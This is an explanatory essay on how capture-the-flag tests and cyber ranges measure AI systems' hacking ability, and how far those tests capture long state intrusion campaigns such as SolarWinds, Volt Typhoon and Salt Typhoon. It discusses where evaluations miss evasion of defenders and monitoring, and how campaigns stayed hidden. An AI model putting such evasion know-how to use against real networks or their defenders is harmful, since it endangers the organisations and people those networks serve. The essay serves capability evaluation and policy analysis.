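# Capture-the-flag tests of AI hacking and months-long intrusion campaigns: what the tests measure and what they miss

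## What the tests measure and what an intrusion campaign is

Capture the flag (CTF) is a security exercise in which the solver breaks into a prepared target to retrieve a hidden string, the flag, which proves success. Students and professionals play CTFs as contests. AI companies and government institutes now set them for AI systems to measure how well those systems can hack without human help. An intrusion campaign is a sustained operation to enter an organisation's systems, stay there and achieve a purpose such as espionage. Governments run some campaigns, and some last for months.

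Designers build a solution into every capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzle. The target stays the same while the solver works on it, and the exercise ends when the solver gets the flag. In an intrusion campaign, the target is an organisation that has tried to leave no way in. The organisation's staff look for intruders and remove the ones they find, its systems change from week to week, and the intruder gets no signal that the job is done. AI systems have become very good at CTF puzzles. How well this predicts their ability to run a campaign depends on what each kind of test contains and what a campaign requires.

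### How a CTF task works

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used public collection of 40 tasks from four competitions. Each task has a written description of the goal, starter files and an evaluator, a small program that checks the answer.

Suppose the target is a practice website for an imaginary library. The description gives the site's address and the flag's location, a page that only the librarian can open. The starter files contain a copy of the site's code, with a dummy flag in place of the real one. The author has left a mistake in the login page's code. A solver who finds the mistake by reading the code can use it on the practice site to open the librarian's page, copy the flag and submit it. The evaluator gives 1 if the submitted flag matches the stored answer and 0 otherwise.

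A language model only produces text, so it needs a scaffold to attempt a capture-the-flag task. A scaffold is software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. In Cybench, the model reads its memory and writes a command. The scaffold runs the command on an isolated computer and adds the output to the memory. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit.

Evaluators often limit how long an AI system can work on one attempt by setting a token budget, the amount of text it may read and write. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.) The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes budgets of up to 50 million tokens for an attempt at a harder CTF and 100 million for an attempt on a whole simulated network in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). Other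 evaluators limit the number of commands instead. Reflection, an AI company, allowed its model 1,000 commands per challenge. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a stronger scaffold could raise the result materially with no change to the model. A CTF score therefore depends on the scaffold and the budget as well as the model.

Evaluators like the format mainly because a program can do the marking. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that AISI often has only a short time with a new model before its release, and checking for one matching string gives a quick answer. Evaluators can also reset the target and repeat the task, hundreds of times if necessary. Hosting is cheap because a task needs at most a handful of containers, isolated software packages that can share one computer. Competitions also already provide human results for comparison. Zhang and colleagues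 use the time the first human team took to solve each task, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. These times probably understate what an ordinary professional would need, because they come from the fastest team on each task.

A score of 0 does not distinguish a model that found the mistake but could not use it from a model that never found it, so Zhang and colleagues also divide their tasks into subtasks and give partial credit. A score of 1 can also mislead, because contestants publish their solutions online and a model may have seen them in training. An ordinary count of solves includes flags that a model remembered or looked up, so *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) reconstructs 1,435 attempts step by step to separate these from flags earned through an attack. Private tasks reduce the risk that a model has already seen the solutions. Reflection used 50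 unpublished challenges from Irregular, a company that supplies security tests.

### From quiz questions to defended networks

CTFs are one level in a series of increasingly demanding tests that evaluators have extended as models improved. The most basic level consists of knowledge questions. SecBench, which *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) lists among the major benchmarks, is a public example. Such tests measure what a model knows about security, but not whether it can use that knowledge. AISI moved on from graded questions early on in its own testing.

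Single CTF tasks, such as those in Cybench, require the model to use tools, read the results and correct its mistakes. Most exercise one skill in a self-contained setting. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that carefully chosen tasks can still stand in for real hacking because some involve flaws found in actual products.

Tasks on real software go further in that direction. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes CyberGym, which draws on 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. The model receives a description of a flaw and the code from before the repair, which averages about 390,000 lines. It must produce an input that crashes the old version but not the repaired one. Nobody planted these flaws for a solver to find or cut the surrounding code down to the size of a puzzle. Each task still concerns one flaw in one program, though, and in CyberGym's main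 setting the description indicates roughly what to look for.

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an attacker must complete many linked steps. AISI's range The Last Ones represents an attack on a corporate network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes it as a chain of 32 steps in nine milestones that ends with the removal of protected data, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Runs can grow so long that the scaffold has to condense the earlier record so the model can continue. In a typical CTF every machine can reach every other, but Ghanem wants ranges with barriers between machines, several operating systems and false trails, so that a solver has to explore, turn back, and apply what it learned in one place to another. The Last Ones is not open to outside researchers. In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai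 and colleagues (2026) built an open equivalent with eight company-like networks and 156 internal machines.

Even a large range can remain a puzzle. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) calls conventional ranges static because the environment changes only in response to the attacker, so the exercise "reduces to a puzzle with a fixed solution". In the paper's dynamic version, AI agents act as active defenders, which are people or AI systems that watch a network during an attack and respond to it. While the attacker is at work, these agents strengthen the machines, look for signs of intrusion and act on what they find.

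Some ranges are partly defended. Several of the networks that Liu and colleagues built contain decoy machines and protective software. AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no deliberately planted route to compromise, whereas CTF players know that somebody left a way in. Zorz (2026) notes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that Zero Energy ran automated protection on its machines but had no security team and no person or AI to respond to an incident.

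All these tests measure an AI system working alone. An uplift study instead measures how much better people perform when a model helps them. The difference matters for state campaigns because a government team could give a model the tasks it does well and leave the rest to staff.

### How an intrusion unfolds

An attack chain is the sequence of stages from first access to the final objective, each of which depends on earlier ones. The best-known model of it comes from the defence company Lockheed Martin and also includes the preparation before first access. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, use its seven stages to organise tests at Google DeepMind. In general terms they are:

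- reconnaissance, in which the attacker learns about the target
- weaponisation, the preparation of tools for it
- delivery of those tools to the target
- exploitation of a weakness there
- installation, which makes the access last
- command and control, a channel through which the attacker directs the tools from outside
- actions on objectives, such as copying documents or disrupting a service.

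MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains from observations of real attacks. It separates tactics, which are an attacker's goals at a given moment (getting in, for example, or moving data out), from techniques, which are the specific methods for reaching them. This gives investigators a shared vocabulary to use alongside the order of events that the chain provides. An intruder may go through the same few stages many times rather than once from start to finish, because each new machine they reach has to be learned about before they can go on.

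A foothold is the first position inside the target network from which an intruder can work further. Dwell time is the time between an intruder's first access and the discovery of the intrusion. Investigators can calculate it only for discovered intrusions, so any average leaves out the most successful ones.

A state operator is a team that carries out intrusion campaigns for or on behalf of a government. Security writers often use the broader term *advanced persistent threat*, usually citing the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The glossary describes an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources who establishes and extends footholds, pursues its objectives repeatedly over an extended period and adapts to defenders' efforts to resist it. The definition doesn't require a government, so a capable criminal group could meet it. It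 also covers an adversary that has not yet stolen or damaged anything and has only put itself in a position to act later. Such an operation succeeds for as long as it keeps its access without being noticed, so no moment in it corresponds to capturing a flag.

Tests cover the attack chain unevenly. Rodriguez and colleagues found in 2025 that evaluators gave most of their attention to exploitation and often overlooked reconnaissance, evasion and persistence (keeping access over time). The gap remains, and *CyberPersistBench* (2026) argues that a captured flag does not show whether an AI system could keep a foothold as a working network goes through ordinary changes. Ghanem said that AISI's ranges at the time skipped the start of the chain and assumed the attacker had already got in, because there are many ways to do so and AISI was more interested in what follows.

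### Four needs of a campaign

Chaining stages means completing many steps that each depend on the ones before, so small failure rates compound. A system with a 95% chance of completing each of 32 steps, and one try at each, would finish the whole chain about 19% of the time (0.95 to the power of 32). Real steps are not independent and an attacker can usually try again, so the figure only illustrates why skill at single tasks does not translate directly into success on a chain. Recovering from errors may matter more than the success rate on any one step.

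Adapting to defenders means noticing that they have acted, or might act, and changing course. An attacker can keep making noisy mistakes against a static target until the budget runs out, but in a defended network one mistake can lose the attacker the foothold and alert the staff to everything the attacker does next. Ghanem says the ability to avoid a monitoring system is probably the first thing to check when assessing this kind of risk, and that suitable CTFs for it are very hard to find.

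Patience is the ability to pursue a goal over weeks or months, including periods when it is best to do nothing. A model with a large token budget can work for a long time without being patient, since tests give no credit for waiting. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025) describes an AI system's performance in a 48-hour contest on industrial control systems, and contrasts that short period with the sustained vigilance and long-term planning of real operations.

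Judgment under uncertainty means deciding, without instructions that settle the matter, which of several leads to follow, whether a discovery is what it appears to be, and when a further step is worth the risk of exposure. According to the same paper, CTF challenges have well-defined goals and participants know that a solution exists, while real security work is full of ambiguous signs and false alarms. This comparison is about defence, but an intruder's position is similar. Ghanem describes an attack on a corporate network as open-ended exploration in which a series of discoveries may lead nowhere.

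The needs overlap: an intruder who goes quiet after an alarm is adapting, waiting and making a judgment at once. The needs are still useful for comparing tests, and the table shows how much each type of test usually involves them, though individual tests vary.

| Type of test | Chaining stages | Defenders | Length of an attempt | What the solver knows at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | None | None | Moments | There is a right answer |
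| Single CTF tasks | A few steps in one task | Usually none | Minutes to hours | There is a solution |
| Tasks on real software | From a flaw to its use | Built-in protections in some tests | Often a few hours | Usually, that there is a flaw |
| Cyber ranges | Dozens of steps across machines | Some automated protection, rarely a response | Hours to days | The goal, but not the route |
| Ranges with active defenders | Many steps across machines | AI agents that respond | An hour or more | The goal, but neither the route nor the defence |

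The tests in the bottom row differ from a real campaign most in how long they last. No type of test in the table lasts for months.

### When a test is valid for a purpose

Psychologists faced a version of this problem when they tried to measure things they could not observe directly, such as personality. In their terms, a test has construct validity if it measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies this idea to AI benchmarks and distinguishes several aspects of it. A benchmark has face validity if it looks like a reasonable representation of the phenomenon, content validity if its tasks cover all the important parts, and criterion validity if its results agree with other evidence about the same phenomenon.

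CTFs have good face validity as tests of hacking, because solving one is a form of hacking. They have poor content validity as tests of the ability to run a campaign, because they leave out most of what the four needs cover. Their criterion validity is harder to judge. Judging it would require a record of campaigns that AI systems had attempted, along with those systems' CTF scores, and the public record of intrusions involving AI is still short.

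A test is valid only for a particular conclusion, so the same score can support one conclusion and fail to support another. A solved CTF is good evidence that a system can find and use a certain kind of flaw unaided, provided it did not remember the answer. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly don't check which conclusions a test supports, and report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* does address this, calling strong CTF performance "necessary but not sufficient" evidence that a model would help real attackers. "Necessary" may be too strong, given the report's own warning that a capable model can score low because its scaffold, the tools around it, is poor. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* stresses that no capability measure estimates how likely an autonomous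 attack is, since that also depends on who has the model and what they want.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access. It drew no conclusion about well-defended networks, because the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Two OpenAI models have since solved Zero Energy, which extends the conclusion to a better-protected network, though nobody was monitoring that one either.

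## What documented state campaigns required

State operators usually work in networks that people monitor, and they have stayed inside some of them for years. Victims, investigators and governments have published enough about three campaigns to allow a comparison with the tests. In the SolarWinds campaign, Russian intelligence officers reached government departments and companies through a software supplier. Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon are Microsoft's names for two Chinese groups, and the names are also used for their campaigns. Volt Typhoon worked inside American infrastructure and Salt Typhoon inside telephone companies. The operators have not explained their decisions, so outsiders can only infer the reason for a pause or a retreat from its timing.

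### SolarWinds

SolarWinds is a Texas company that sells software for managing computer networks. According to a timeline the company published in January 2021, the intruders entered its systems in early September 2019. About a week later they began a rehearsal, adding harmless code to one of its products. The rehearsal ended in early November, and the timeline shows no further change to the product until February 2020, when they prepared the malicious version. Customers began to receive it in a routine update in late March. In June the intruders removed their code from the company's systems, although nobody had found it. They could no longer use it to tamper with later updates, but they left less evidence behind.

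As many as 18,000 customers installed the update. In February 2021 the White House said that the operators had then compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, less than 1% of the organisations open to them. The planted code also did nothing for up to two weeks after installation. The operators gave up a great deal of possible intelligence, probably because every further intrusion would have given another security team a chance to catch them.

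Suppose, for illustration, that operators are inside 100 organisations, and that each organisation has a 1% chance per month of noticing them, independently of the others. The chance that none notices for nine months is 0.99 to the power of 900, or about 1 in 8,500. If the monthly chance is 0.1%, the chance of staying unnoticed rises to about 41%. One victim that notices can warn all the others, so a campaign against many victims needs a far lower rate of mistakes than an intrusion into one.

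The SolarWinds campaign ended after staff at FireEye, a security company that used SolarWinds' software, noticed in late 2020 that somebody had registered a second phone to an employee's account without the employee's knowledge. The investigation that followed led back to an update of that software. FireEye published its findings in December, about 15 months after the first entry on SolarWinds' timeline of the attack. SolarWinds' chief executive later said that investigators had found signs of activity from January 2019, which would add another eight months. In April 2021, the US government attributed the campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

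SolarWinds best illustrates two of the four needs, chaining and judgment. The operators had to compromise the supplier before they could start on any customer, and then decide which few customers were worth the risk.

### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon came to light in May 2023, when Microsoft saw the group taking data from critical infrastructure organisations in the US territory of Guam, according to SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Rebuilding Botnet*. The main official account is a US-led advisory from February 2024, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre republished as *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*. The agencies that issued it had seen signs that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. They judged that the group was preparing to disrupt services in a future crisis, because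 many of the targets had little value for spying.

No public account describes the group using this access to cause a disruption. The group held back for five years, the clearest case of patience in the three campaigns, but its operators stayed active. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, they studied each organisation at length before breaking in, adapted their methods to it, and afterwards kept spending resources on maintaining their access and understanding the network. Over five years, an organisation replaces equipment, changes passwords and reorganises departments, so an intruder who did nothing would probably lose access.

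The group also had to adapt when defenders acted. It had hidden its activity behind a covert network of hijacked routers, which the FBI and the US Justice Department disrupted in early 2024. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the operators then relied more heavily on another covert network, according to Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the American telecoms company Lumen. They had been using it since late 2023, so they already had a replacement when they lost the first.

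The replacement took a lot of work to run. The operators assembled and dismantled parts of it every day, worked in sessions that averaged about four hours, and cleaned up extensively after themselves. Michael Horka, who led the research, told Kapko that this effort went only into making the operations hard to discover and trace, not into entering the final targets. Horka said of the many kinds of equipment involved, "The diversity matters, but the discipline matters even more." The group gave up the convenience of a stable base and continuous access.

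Black Lotus Labs has notified hundreds of victims, including water, energy and transport organisations, but warns that it cannot give a complete count. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, describes a three-year operation and cites sources who said it had also affected Energy Department facilities. On this evidence, neither the exposure in 2023 nor the official action in 2024 ended the campaign.

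### Salt Typhoon

Security and intelligence agencies from 13 countries dated Salt Typhoon's operations to at least 2021 in an August 2025 advisory, *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (NSA, 2025). The advisory draws on investigations in several countries up to July 2025 (CISA, 2025). The public learned of the campaign in 2024, when it had been running for about three years.

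*US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that by then the group had breached at least nine large American telecoms and broadband providers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. The intruders reached systems that the companies use to comply with court-approved wiretaps, and targeted the communications of Donald Trump and JD Vance, among others. Choosing telecoms shows judgment about the campaign as a whole, because a telephone company carries the communications of many people an intelligence service wants to follow, and breaching it spares the operators a separate intrusion for each of them.

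Defenders had some warning. According to Gallagher, a report that CISA commissioned and received in June 2022 found major structural weaknesses in the country's telecoms networks. CISA withheld it from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publication in 2022 would have given Congress time to prevent the intrusions. His claim is hard to establish, partly because two former officials told Gallagher that the operators did not get in through the best-known weakness in the report.

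Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said in January 2025 that the agency's analysts had earlier found the same operators on federal networks without recognising the larger campaign. The agencies that signed the 2025 advisory still reported a critical gap in their information about how the operators first got in.

The NSA and its partners had seen this group use only publicly known flaws, with considerable success. The operators may have been saving rarer methods for better-protected targets, or they may never have needed them. They sometimes returned to a system they had entered earlier, which suggests that they collected access before deciding how to use it. They also used one company's trusted connections to reach others, so the campaign involved chaining intrusions across organisations as well as machines.

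Exposure does not seem to have stopped this group either. ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system* cites a Financial Times report that the group was probably behind an intrusion into the email of US congressional staff, which investigators discovered in December 2025. One of the affected committees was the House Select Committee on China, whose *Stranger Pings* (August 2026) is the latest official account.

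The committee investigated three Chinese state telecoms companies that kept equipment and connections in the United States after regulators had restricted their business there. Defense One's *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (2026) reports that a China Mobile network appeared at least 192 times on routes to Salt Typhoon's servers over four days in September 2024, as the campaign was becoming public. The committee argues that this helped keep the servers reachable while defenders tried to cut them off. It does not allege that the company's American staff knew, and accepts that the routing evidence does not definitively tie the company to the campaign. The finding is little help in identifying who carried out the intrusions, but it shows how much a state's operators can gain from commercial networks they did not have to build.

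### How typical such long access is

Most intrusions that investigators examine are much shorter. The best-known statistics come from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, which investigates breaches for clients. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers investigations in 2025 and puts the median dwell time at 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Half of the intrusions therefore lasted two weeks or less before somebody discovered them. For espionage the median was 122 days, as it was for cases in which North Koreans had obtained remote IT jobs under false identities. One set of cases, which all involved a hidden access tool called BRICKSTORM, averaged 393 days. (An average is not directly comparable with a median, since a few very long cases can raise it a great deal.)

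The overall figure is low mainly because much of Mandiant's work concerns crime. Of the groups it observed in 2025, 41% were financially motivated and 16% were espionage groups. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, writes that criminals optimise for speed and espionage groups for persistence. Many criminals also end their own dwell time on purpose, because they have to contact the victim to demand money. Spies have no such reason to reveal themselves. In 44% of ransomware cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers.

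Campaigns like Volt Typhoon therefore sit in the tail of the distribution, among the few intrusions that last far longer than most. The length of these intrusions barely affects the median. If 10 of 100 intrusions last more than four months, the median is the same whether those ten last five months or five years. A low median is good news about ordinary crime, but it is little help to a government estimating how long a capable state operator could stay in a network.

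The longest intrusions probably last longer than the records show, because the records cover only discovered intrusions and investigators can't always tell when those began. Mandiant notes that many organisations keep activity logs for only 90 days, so an investigator who arrives after 393 days may find no trace of how the intruder got in. Some intruders also destroy evidence. A published dwell time is therefore best read as the minimum that the surviving evidence supports. In the SolarWinds case, later findings suggested that the intruders were active as early as January 2019.

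Undiscovered campaigns also skew the public record of state operators' skill. All three campaigns here became known through some failure of secrecy, so the best-hidden operations may look different, perhaps with fewer victims or longer pauses. Unpublicized failures skew the record in the opposite direction. If a state team loses its foothold after two days, the victim may never learn that a government was involved, and nobody publishes a timeline. The famous cases therefore make state operators look more uniformly patient than they may be. These cases are good evidence of what some campaigns required, but they reveal little about how often states succeed.

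### Speed, intensity and control

Political scientists have tried to explain why these operations take so long. Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) starts from the fact that hackers work secretly through systems that belong to someone else. They have to find a suitable weakness, exploit it without being detected, gain control of the system, and keep that control until the operation has achieved its purpose. A victim who notices at any point can usually stop the operation.

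Maschmeyer argues that speed, intensity and control conflict with one another. *Speed* is how soon an operation produces effects after it starts. *Intensity* combines the severity of the effects on each target with the number of targets affected. *Control* covers both the target system and the effects of manipulating it. Operators who hurry have less time to learn how a system works, so they make more mistakes and lose control. Those who attack more systems give more people a chance to discover them. Greater control takes more preparation and usually means limiting how far the operation spreads. In Maschmeyer's view, an operation can maximize at most two of the three, and one that maximizes intensity and control will be extremely slow.

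The evidence comes from five Russian operations against Ukraine. Two of them, NotPetya and BadRabbit, are useful to compare because the same Russian group released both destructive programs in 2017, using largely the same code. NotPetya took six months to develop and spread automatically. BadRabbit took twelve months, did not spread by itself, and did damage that its makers could reverse. It reached only about 200 targets and had little effect. More time brought more control and less intensity, as the theory predicts. But the control was far from complete, since 65% of BadRabbit's victims were in Russia even though the operation was against Ukraine.

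Maschmeyer's study covers operations that manipulate, disrupt or damage systems. It excludes those that only collect information, such as SolarWinds and Salt Typhoon, though its reasoning about discovery still seems to apply to them. The SolarWinds operators had access on an enormous scale and gave most of it up, apparently to stay hidden. Salt Typhoon gained wide and deep access, but did so over about three years, which fits the prediction that such an operation will be slow.

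Volt Typhoon is the only one of the three campaigns that aimed at disruption, and it has not yet tested Maschmeyer's trilemma. He measures speed by the time an operation takes to produce effects, and Volt Typhoon has produced none so far. Still, five years of preparation certainly looks like a sacrifice of speed. The trilemma's central question is whether the group could now disrupt many services at once and keep the results within the limits its government wanted, and nobody outside the group can answer that.

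These campaigns are also a weak test of a theory about trade-offs, because all three were slow and such a theory needs fast cases for comparison. Campaigns that moved quickly and failed are the least likely to have a public history.

Healey (2022) objected that Maschmeyer's low estimate of what cyber operations can achieve leaves out several important factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that all operations that depend on secret exploitation face the trilemma and become less attractive as a state's goals become more important and urgent.

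Neslony (2026) raises a more practical challenge in *Cyber Operations Aren't Slow — Our Thinking Is*. Neslony, who spent more than 20 years in American cyber operations, accepts that the trade-off describes how US Cyber Command has worked, but attributes it to the way the force was organised. The force inherited the patient habits of an intelligence agency, depends on a few developers for its tools, and needs approval from senior officials who are far from the situation. The essay opens with a hostage case in which special forces needed a location within 30 minutes. Neslony believes a better-organised force could deliver speed, intensity and control together, and that Cyber Command's few dozen most skilled people already do.

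The disagreement is about what makes operations slow. A state can shorten the wait for a tool or an approval, but learning an unfamiliar network without alerting its owners takes time for any organisation. Neslony's example concerns finding one person quickly, and he concedes in the same essay that operations with serious effects on well-protected targets take months or years to develop. Most of Maschmeyer's argument therefore still holds for campaigns like the three here. Part of the delay does come from a shortage of staff, and Neslony expects AI agents to take over time-consuming work such as reconnaissance. That would ease the shortage, but a defender could still notice the intrusion.

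### What states have to build

In *No Shortcuts* (2022), Max Smeets, a scholar of cyber conflict, asks why so few of the many governments that announce a military cyber force manage to use one. Smeets divides what a force needs into five elements: people, exploits (ways of using a particular flaw), tools, infrastructure and organisation. Smeets considers people the most important, although public discussion tends to concentrate on exploits, especially those for flaws nobody else knows about. Besides hackers, a force needs developers, testers, system administrators, analysts, language specialists and lawyers. Infrastructure includes the systems a team uses during an operation and the places where it trains and tests its tools.

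Salt Typhoon supports this account most directly, since investigators found that the group had considerable success with flaws that were already public. Volt Typhoon did use some previously unknown flaws, according to Kapko, but they would have been much less useful without the covert network and the group's discipline in running it. In the SolarWinds campaign, the operators tested their method on the real product and then waited months to use it, which requires an organisation that can go that long without results.

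In 2025, exploits were still the most common way into the networks that Mandiant investigated, as they had been for the previous five years, and accounted for 32% of cases. The documented campaigns are more consistent with a narrower version of Smeets's claim, in which exploits get operators into a network and the other elements determine how long they can stay. Russia and China had large intelligence services long before these campaigns. Their successes show that a well-equipped state can run them, but not that a state without such services would fail, which is also part of the argument.

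States can buy some of the capabilities they lack. The NSA and its partners linked Salt Typhoon's activity to at least three Chinese companies that sell cyber products and services to the Chinese military and the Ministry of State Security. The Washington Times (2026) reported that another company, Integrity Technology Group, controlled a covert network of more than 200,000 hijacked devices that a different Chinese group used. According to Defense One, American prosecutors allege that a third supplier, i-SOON, worked with at least 43 intelligence or police bureaus, though no court has yet tested the charges. Buying from such companies saves a government time, but the government still has to decide what it wants and make use of what it gets.

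### The operator and the organisation

A campaign therefore needs both an operator who makes decisions inside the target network and an organisation that provides most of what makes those decisions possible and useful.

| Part of the work | What an operator does | What an organisation supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Chooses the next machine or account | Decides which companies and people are worth the risk |
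| Access | Finds a way through the network | Provides tools and the covert networks that hide their use |
| Secrecy | Looks for signs of discovery and limits activity | Sets the acceptable risk and replaces what defenders take down |
| Information | Recognises and copies useful material | Translates it, analyses it and asks for more |
| Authority | Works within set limits | Obtains legal or political approval and bears the consequences |
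| Time | Works in sessions of hours | Keeps the campaign going as staff and priorities change |

State campaigns involve a lot of people. US Cyber Command's operational force has about 6,200 people in 135 teams, according to Neslony. Most of its operators can run tools that others have built but cannot write new ones, so an operation may stall when the target does not match the tool. Russia and China do not publish comparable figures, but Volt Typhoon kept its access for so long that the same people are unlikely to have done all the work. Somebody had to pass on five years of knowledge about each network.

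The two columns overlap somewhat. The SolarWinds operators needed some idea of what their government wanted to know in order to choose about a hundred victims from 18,000, and an operator who sees a sign of discovery may have only minutes to react, with no time to consult anyone. The organisation must judge in advance how much risk a target justifies, and the operator must judge whether a particular step exceeds it.

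CTFs and cyber ranges test parts of the operator's column. Their designers choose the target, provide the tools and authorise the attack before the model starts. A high score on a range is more informative for a government that already has what is in the right-hand column than for a small group that doesn't. Such a government can share the operator's work with an AI system, as people did in some recent intrusions. The small group would still need to find covert infrastructure, keep it running for months, and understand what it had stolen.

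## Three views of what the scores mean

People who accept the same test results still disagree about how much of an operator's work an AI system could take over. Some argue that high scores overstate how ready AI systems are for an intrusion campaign. Others treat a score as the least a system can do. A third view is that a patient human campaign is the wrong standard, because AI will mainly make operations faster, cheaper and more numerous. Few institutions hold only one of these views. AISI, for example, has warned both that its ranges lack active defenders and that the models it tested might have done better with a different set-up.

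### Scores as an overstatement

Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* (late 2025) starts by distinguishing a task from an operation. Most tests at the time set a single task, such as exploiting one flaw or getting past one firewall. Irregular considers these tests very useful but insufficient. Organisations have become better at security, so an attacker often has to chain many tasks to achieve anything.

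The company had two results to support this. Recent models scored so high on its single-task tests, including those rated as hard, that the tests could barely separate them. Yet no model it tested could solve any of the scenarios in its new suite, which drew on real attacks. If single-task scores predicted success in operations, the best models should have solved at least one.

Irregular sells tests, so it has a commercial reason to find the older ones inadequate. Researchers without that interest make a similar complaint. Ghanem, speaking for AISI in February 2025, gave several reasons why the gaps in ordinary tests are not random. People play CTFs for fun, so their designers leave out the dull parts of an intrusion, such as long reconnaissance, which are probably among the parts that hold attackers back. Ranges for training human staff often offer few choices, because each is meant to teach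 a particular skill. And the people who could build a realistic, well-defended network are busy defending real ones. If tests mostly omit work that is dull or hard to simulate, and campaigns consist largely of such work, a high score is a biased as well as incomplete guide to campaigns.

A planted route helps even a solver who doesn't know where it is. Because the solver knows that a solution exists, they never have to decide whether to give up, and each dead end narrows the search. An intruder in a well-run organisation's network may have no way forward at an acceptable risk, and has to recognise this before the staff notice the attempts.

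Finding the flag also confirms success instantly. In their 2025 tests at Google DeepMind, Rodriguez and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the flag appeared anywhere in the model's command, the command's output or the model's reply, so a model could succeed without recognising what it had found. A spy who has copied a million documents gets no such confirmation and needs people who understand the subject to work out whether the documents include anything useful. Ghanem adds that CTFs mostly do not test whether the attacker could get data out of the network or cause an effect beyond it.

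In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a June 2026 paper from RAND, an American research institute, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues found that AI agents could solve CTFs that had defeated most people a year earlier. They concluded that evaluations now need active defenders. They also pointed out that tests of attack alone ignore the help that AI gives defenders. A model may break into a network that resembles last year's, but the owner of a real network can use an equally good model to find and fix the same flaws first.

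Sperisen and colleagues still think it reasonable to assume that unskilled people can already use the models to attack many unpatched systems, or will be able to very soon. They question how much people can still learn from the existing tests now that models pass them.

The best reply is that evaluators have been removing the artificial advantages and the models have kept succeeding. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results from CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of multi-stage operations that require planning, adaptation and recovery from failures. Irregular wrote in late 2025 that no model could solve its scenarios. Within about a year, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on 9 of the benchmark's 10 scenarios. It also solved 86 of 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, a test on current, real software and hardware with no planted flaws. AISI's Zero Energy range had no planted route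 either.

Zorz notes that Zero Energy, unlike most organisations' networks, had no real users and none of the clutter that old systems leave behind. Careless users and old systems usually help an attacker, so some real networks would be easier to enter than the test network. But these results are a much better answer to the complaint about planted routes than to the complaint about defenders, because nobody responded to the attacks on Zero Energy and Irregular reports no results against a live security team.

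### Scores as a floor

The argument for treating scores as a floor is that evaluators are more likely to miss an ability that exists than to record one that doesn't, provided the model did not already know the answer. An AI system that breaks into a test network has shown that it can do so under those conditions. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but the cause may also be a poor scaffold, a small token budget or an unhelpful instruction.

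AISI applied this reasoning to its December 2026 result. Two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but according to Zorz, AISI pointed out that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the model could still improve the results. A model that always succeeds can still become faster or cheaper, or get through a harder network. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, a figure that may be more useful to a state operator.

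Some tests severely limit each attempt. Rodriguez and colleagues gave their model 30 turns per challenge, with one command per turn. Reflection has since allowed 1,000 commands. Under the 30-command limit, a model that was close to a solution when it ran out of turns got the same score as one that had made no progress, so the 2025 results depended partly on the limit.

A score can also go out of date when a developer improves an existing model. AISI found that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete Cooling Tower, a range that no model had finished before, and concluded that further work on an existing model can change estimates of the best available capability. A test run before a model's release may therefore measure a weaker system than the one people eventually use.

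Models can also do more with human help than their unaided scores show. Ghanem describes what AISI calls task-based probing, in which an expert chooses a hard task and works with the model to see what it needs to solve it. The expert may offer hints between the model's steps. If one hint is enough, a model that scored 0 unaided was much closer to success than its score suggested. A state team could give such hints whenever the model got stuck.

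People who see the scores as a floor also point to past predictions that failed. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google DeepMind tested in 2025, solved 11 of 50 challenges. It made simple typing errors in commands, fell back on generic strategies and repeated small variations of a failed approach. A reader could reasonably have concluded that language models lacked the accuracy and creativity for long attacks. By December 2026, AISI was describing models that formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

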